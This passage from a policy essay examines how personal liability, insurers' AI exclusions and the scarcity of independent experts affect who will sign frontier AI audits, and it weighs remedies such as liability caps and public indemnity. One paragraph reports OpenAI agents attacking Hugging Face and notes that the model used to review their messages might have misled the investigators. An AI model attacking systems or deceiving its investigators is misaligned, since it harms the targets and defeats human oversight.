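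In October 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief, Tim Brown, alleging that they had overstated the company's security and played down its risks. Hackers had used SolarWinds software to break into its customers' systems. A judge threw out most of the case in July 2024. He held that some of the charges "impermissibly rely on hindsight and speculation" (quoted by CISO2CISO). The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025.

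Concern about personal liability continued after the lawsuit ended. BetaNews' *70 percent of cybersecurity leaders worry about personal liability* reports on a survey of 400 IT decision-makers for the security firm BlackFog, in which 70 percent had a lower opinion of the security chief's role after hearing about such cases. About a third called it a "no-win" situation, in which security chiefs face trouble inside the company if they report failings and prosecution if they don't. Help Net Security's *The CISO role keeps getting heavier* cites a 2026 report by another vendor, Splunk, that found 78 percent of security chiefs were concerned about their own liability, up from 56 percent a year earlier.

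These companies sell security products, so they have some interest in customers being nervous. More importantly, the surveys measure worry, not how many people left or refused a job. As the doctors show, the gap between worry and action can be large.

The surveys cast doubt on the assumption that signers know their own risk. Gartner's *Are U.S. Organizations Insuring Against CISO Liability Risk?* found that only 27 of 100 leaders thoroughly understood their potential legal liability for a security incident. Among those whose organisations had cyber insurance, nearly a third didn't know whether it could protect them. People who know this little about their exposure cannot sort themselves as the careful and careless experts did. Some will overestimate the risk and turn down jobs, while others will unknowingly accept jobs that could ruin them.

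Sullivan's case shows how liability can fail to deter dishonest candidates more than honest ones. The jury convicted him of concealment, not of being hacked, which should reassure honest security chiefs and alarm dishonest ones. But people who have heard only that a security chief was convicted may react the same way whether they are honest or not.

One benefit of the fear of personal liability is that it has let security chiefs bargain for more power and protection. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISO Liability Risks Spur Policy Changes at 93% of Organizations* reports that 41 percent of organisations gave their security chief a larger part in the board's strategic decisions, and 38 percent improved legal support for security staff, including by buying liability insurance. Security chiefs could bargain because companies cannot easily do without one. An outside evaluator whom the developer can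 replace has less bargaining power.

### Few people can assess frontier AI

The Illinois audit duty begins in 2028, and developers may struggle to find auditors. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects the Act's requirements to shrink the pool of auditors significantly in the short term. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or institutional independence. The firm advises developers to start looking now and suggests that cybersecurity auditors might learn AI safety in time.

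It is hard to find evaluators who are both expert and independent. People learn about frontier models mainly by working for a developer, which often pays them partly in shares, or by testing models that a developer lets them use. An audit firm that hires a former employee who kept those shares would at least have to disclose the conflict in its report. Developers also want to hire the same people, so a good evaluator gives up a large salary to stay independent. The acceptance rule counts that salary as part of the cost of her effort, and she may decline the role before she considers liability.

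Those who remain depend on the companies they assess. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the ASSURE Act, says in Lost Coast Outpost's *'Evaluators' Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) that evaluators have told her they must be careful about what they say because "we want them to let us back in". Her account is second-hand, and she has a bill to promote. But evaluators have little reason to admit this under their own names, and their incentive to be careful is plain enough. The same article reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 in favour of standards for independent evaluation. Agreed standards would help evaluators refuse unreasonable restrictions.

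Investigators can also depend on the company they are investigating for computing. METR's six-day investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face used about $400,000 of AI computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). That amount is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire limited audit. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the METR report, called the exercise a "slop-vestigation". The investigators used an OpenAI model to read more than 70,000 messages among about 1,200 agents. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

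It takes some nerve to be so frank in public when the company under investigation is paying for the computing. A harsh liability rule might well deter an evaluator like that, because he knows exactly how weak the evidence is. An evaluator who trusted the model's summary would see less to worry about.

Nobody appears to have surveyed evaluators about whether they would sign under personal liability, so a legislature can only guess how many of this small group a new penalty would drive away.

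### Insurers are excluding AI

Insurance could reassure them, but insurers have been excluding AI-related claims. In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for three kinds of policy, including *errors and omissions* cover, an American name for professional indemnity insurance. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), it excludes claims over the use or development of AI, the policyholder's own procedures relating to AI, and any breach of a legal duty concerning the use of AI. The exclusion would apply to almost any claim against an evaluator who tests models and uses AI agents to read the logs.

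In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for injury and damage arising from generative AI. The exclusions apply to general business liability policies, which often don't cover professional advice, so they matter more to companies that build and use AI than to evaluators. They could still affect evaluators indirectly, because a victim who cannot collect from a developer's insurer has more reason to sue someone else.

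State regulators have been letting insurers use such exclusions, with Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approving the most requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. The exclusions could spread widely because ISO forms underlie about 82 percent of American property and casualty policies. But Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not yet know how many insurers had adopted them. No leading court decision has settled what they cover.

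Lam defends the exclusions by arguing that an insurer that cannot exclude AI might refuse to cover the customer at all. This is a fair point for a bakery that uses a chatbot, since the bakery keeps its cover for fires and falls, but it helps an evaluator little because the evaluator's whole business is excluded.

In the invented example, losing the $2 million policy raises the careful expert's uninsured loss to $5 million. Her expected cost becomes

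$40,000 + 0.005 × $5,000,000 = $65,000,

and she turns down the $60,000 fee. An expert who hasn't read the exclusion still thinks he has insurance, and accepts. The change may also be hard to notice. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, warns that insurers sometimes narrow a policy through its definitions without adding anything labelled as an AI exclusion.

Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, three lawyers who write about the British market, note that some insurers are considering more targeted cover. Fenwick reports that others have begun to sell explicit AI cover, though few customers have bought it yet. The ordinary market recovered within a few years after Grenfell, and it may do so again. But insurers could check a wall assessor's work against PAS 9980. Frontier AI evaluators have no agreed equivalent, so an insurer cannot easily tell a careful evaluator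 from a careless one and may charge both the premium it would charge the careless one.

### Whom each remedy would attract

A government that wants more signers could reduce what they stand to lose, but this may attract the wrong people. The two invented experts, with their $3 million uninsured loss and $60,000 fee, show how the main remedies differ:

| Remedy | Who accepts | What could go wrong |
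|---|---|---|
| Cap the signer's own loss at $2 million | Only the careful expert | Victims need another source of compensation |
| Public indemnity for the whole loss | Both, and the careless one would do it for less | The public pays for careless work unless somebody screens and audits the signers |
| Firm-level cover for the whole loss | Whomever the firm chooses | The firm may have little money, or may want an agreeable signer |
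| Five signers who each bear a fifth | Both | Each may rely on the other four to check |
| Protection for refusing to sign | More people who are willing to refuse | A lost contract is hard to trace to a refusal |

In theory, a cap on liability works best. At $2 million, the job costs the careful expert $50,000 and the careless one $90,000, so she still accepts it, with more margin, and he still declines. A real legislature would not know these numbers and might set the cap too low. Below $1.25 million, the careless expert would accept the job again, and below about $860,000 he could underbid the careful one. The cap would have to be in a statute to bind injured third parties, and the developer should be liable for damages above it.

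Public indemnity brings in the most people, including those who care least about doing the work well. The Grenfell scheme dealt with this by accepting only accredited assessors and auditing their work. An AI scheme would need both safeguards from the start, and would need to be ready when the audit duty begins, because the wall assessors' experience suggests that a late scheme helps few people.

With firm-level cover, an employee doesn't have to risk her house when she gives an opinion, so cautious people can take the job, and her employer has a reason to check her work. But liability also affects which firms accept. Suppose an uninsured catastrophe would cost an audit firm $100 million, and even a careful firm faces a 0.5 percent chance of it. The expected loss is $500,000, which would use up most or all of the fee for a limited audit. A firm with only $2 million in assets can lose no more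 than that, so its expected loss is $10,000. The firms least able to pay victims would therefore be the most willing to sign.

Requiring every firm to carry minimum cover would fix this, if insurers would sell it. Fenwick suggests that companies facing AI exclusions consider a *captive*, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. A small evaluator could not fund one alone, but several might own one jointly, which would give them a financial reason to keep careless evaluators out.

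Panels share the risk, but if each member's share is too small, liability no longer deters careless experts more than careful ones. If five experts each bear $600,000 of the loss and each receive the full fee, the job costs the careful expert $43,000 and the careless one $34,000. Making each member liable for the whole loss would restore the deterrent to careless experts, but might deter everyone else too. Serving on a panel does not guarantee protection from prosecution either, since the L'Aquila court convicted all seven defendants, who had taken part in the same meeting.

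The better argument for a panel is that a developer cannot easily punish it. The European Union appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts in June 2026. According to TNW, the panel can issue an alert about a dangerous general-purpose model, which allows the European Commission to investigate. Its members do not sign off releases, but a similar pool could supply signers whom the developer neither chooses nor pays. An expert who refused to sign would not have to worry about losing her next contract with the developer.

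The fear of losing future work by refusing to sign can keep honest people out even if liability is zero. Suppose the careful expert thinks there is a 10 percent chance that she will have to refuse, and that refusing would cost her $200,000 in future work. This raises her expected cost from $55,000 to $75,000, so she declines the $60,000 fee. Someone who would sign anything doesn't face this added cost. Reducing liability would help both of them, while protecting experts who refuse to sign would help only the careful one.

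Current law gives an outside auditor little of this protection. Latham & Watkins explain that the Illinois Act forbids developers to retaliate against employees who assess the risk of serious safety incidents and report a danger to the authorities. An outside auditor is not the developer's employee, and the developer can hire another firm next year. A regulator could assign the auditor for a fixed term of several years and guarantee her fee whether or not she signs. The developer would then gain nothing by looking for someone more agreeable, and she could refuse to sign without losing the next year's work.
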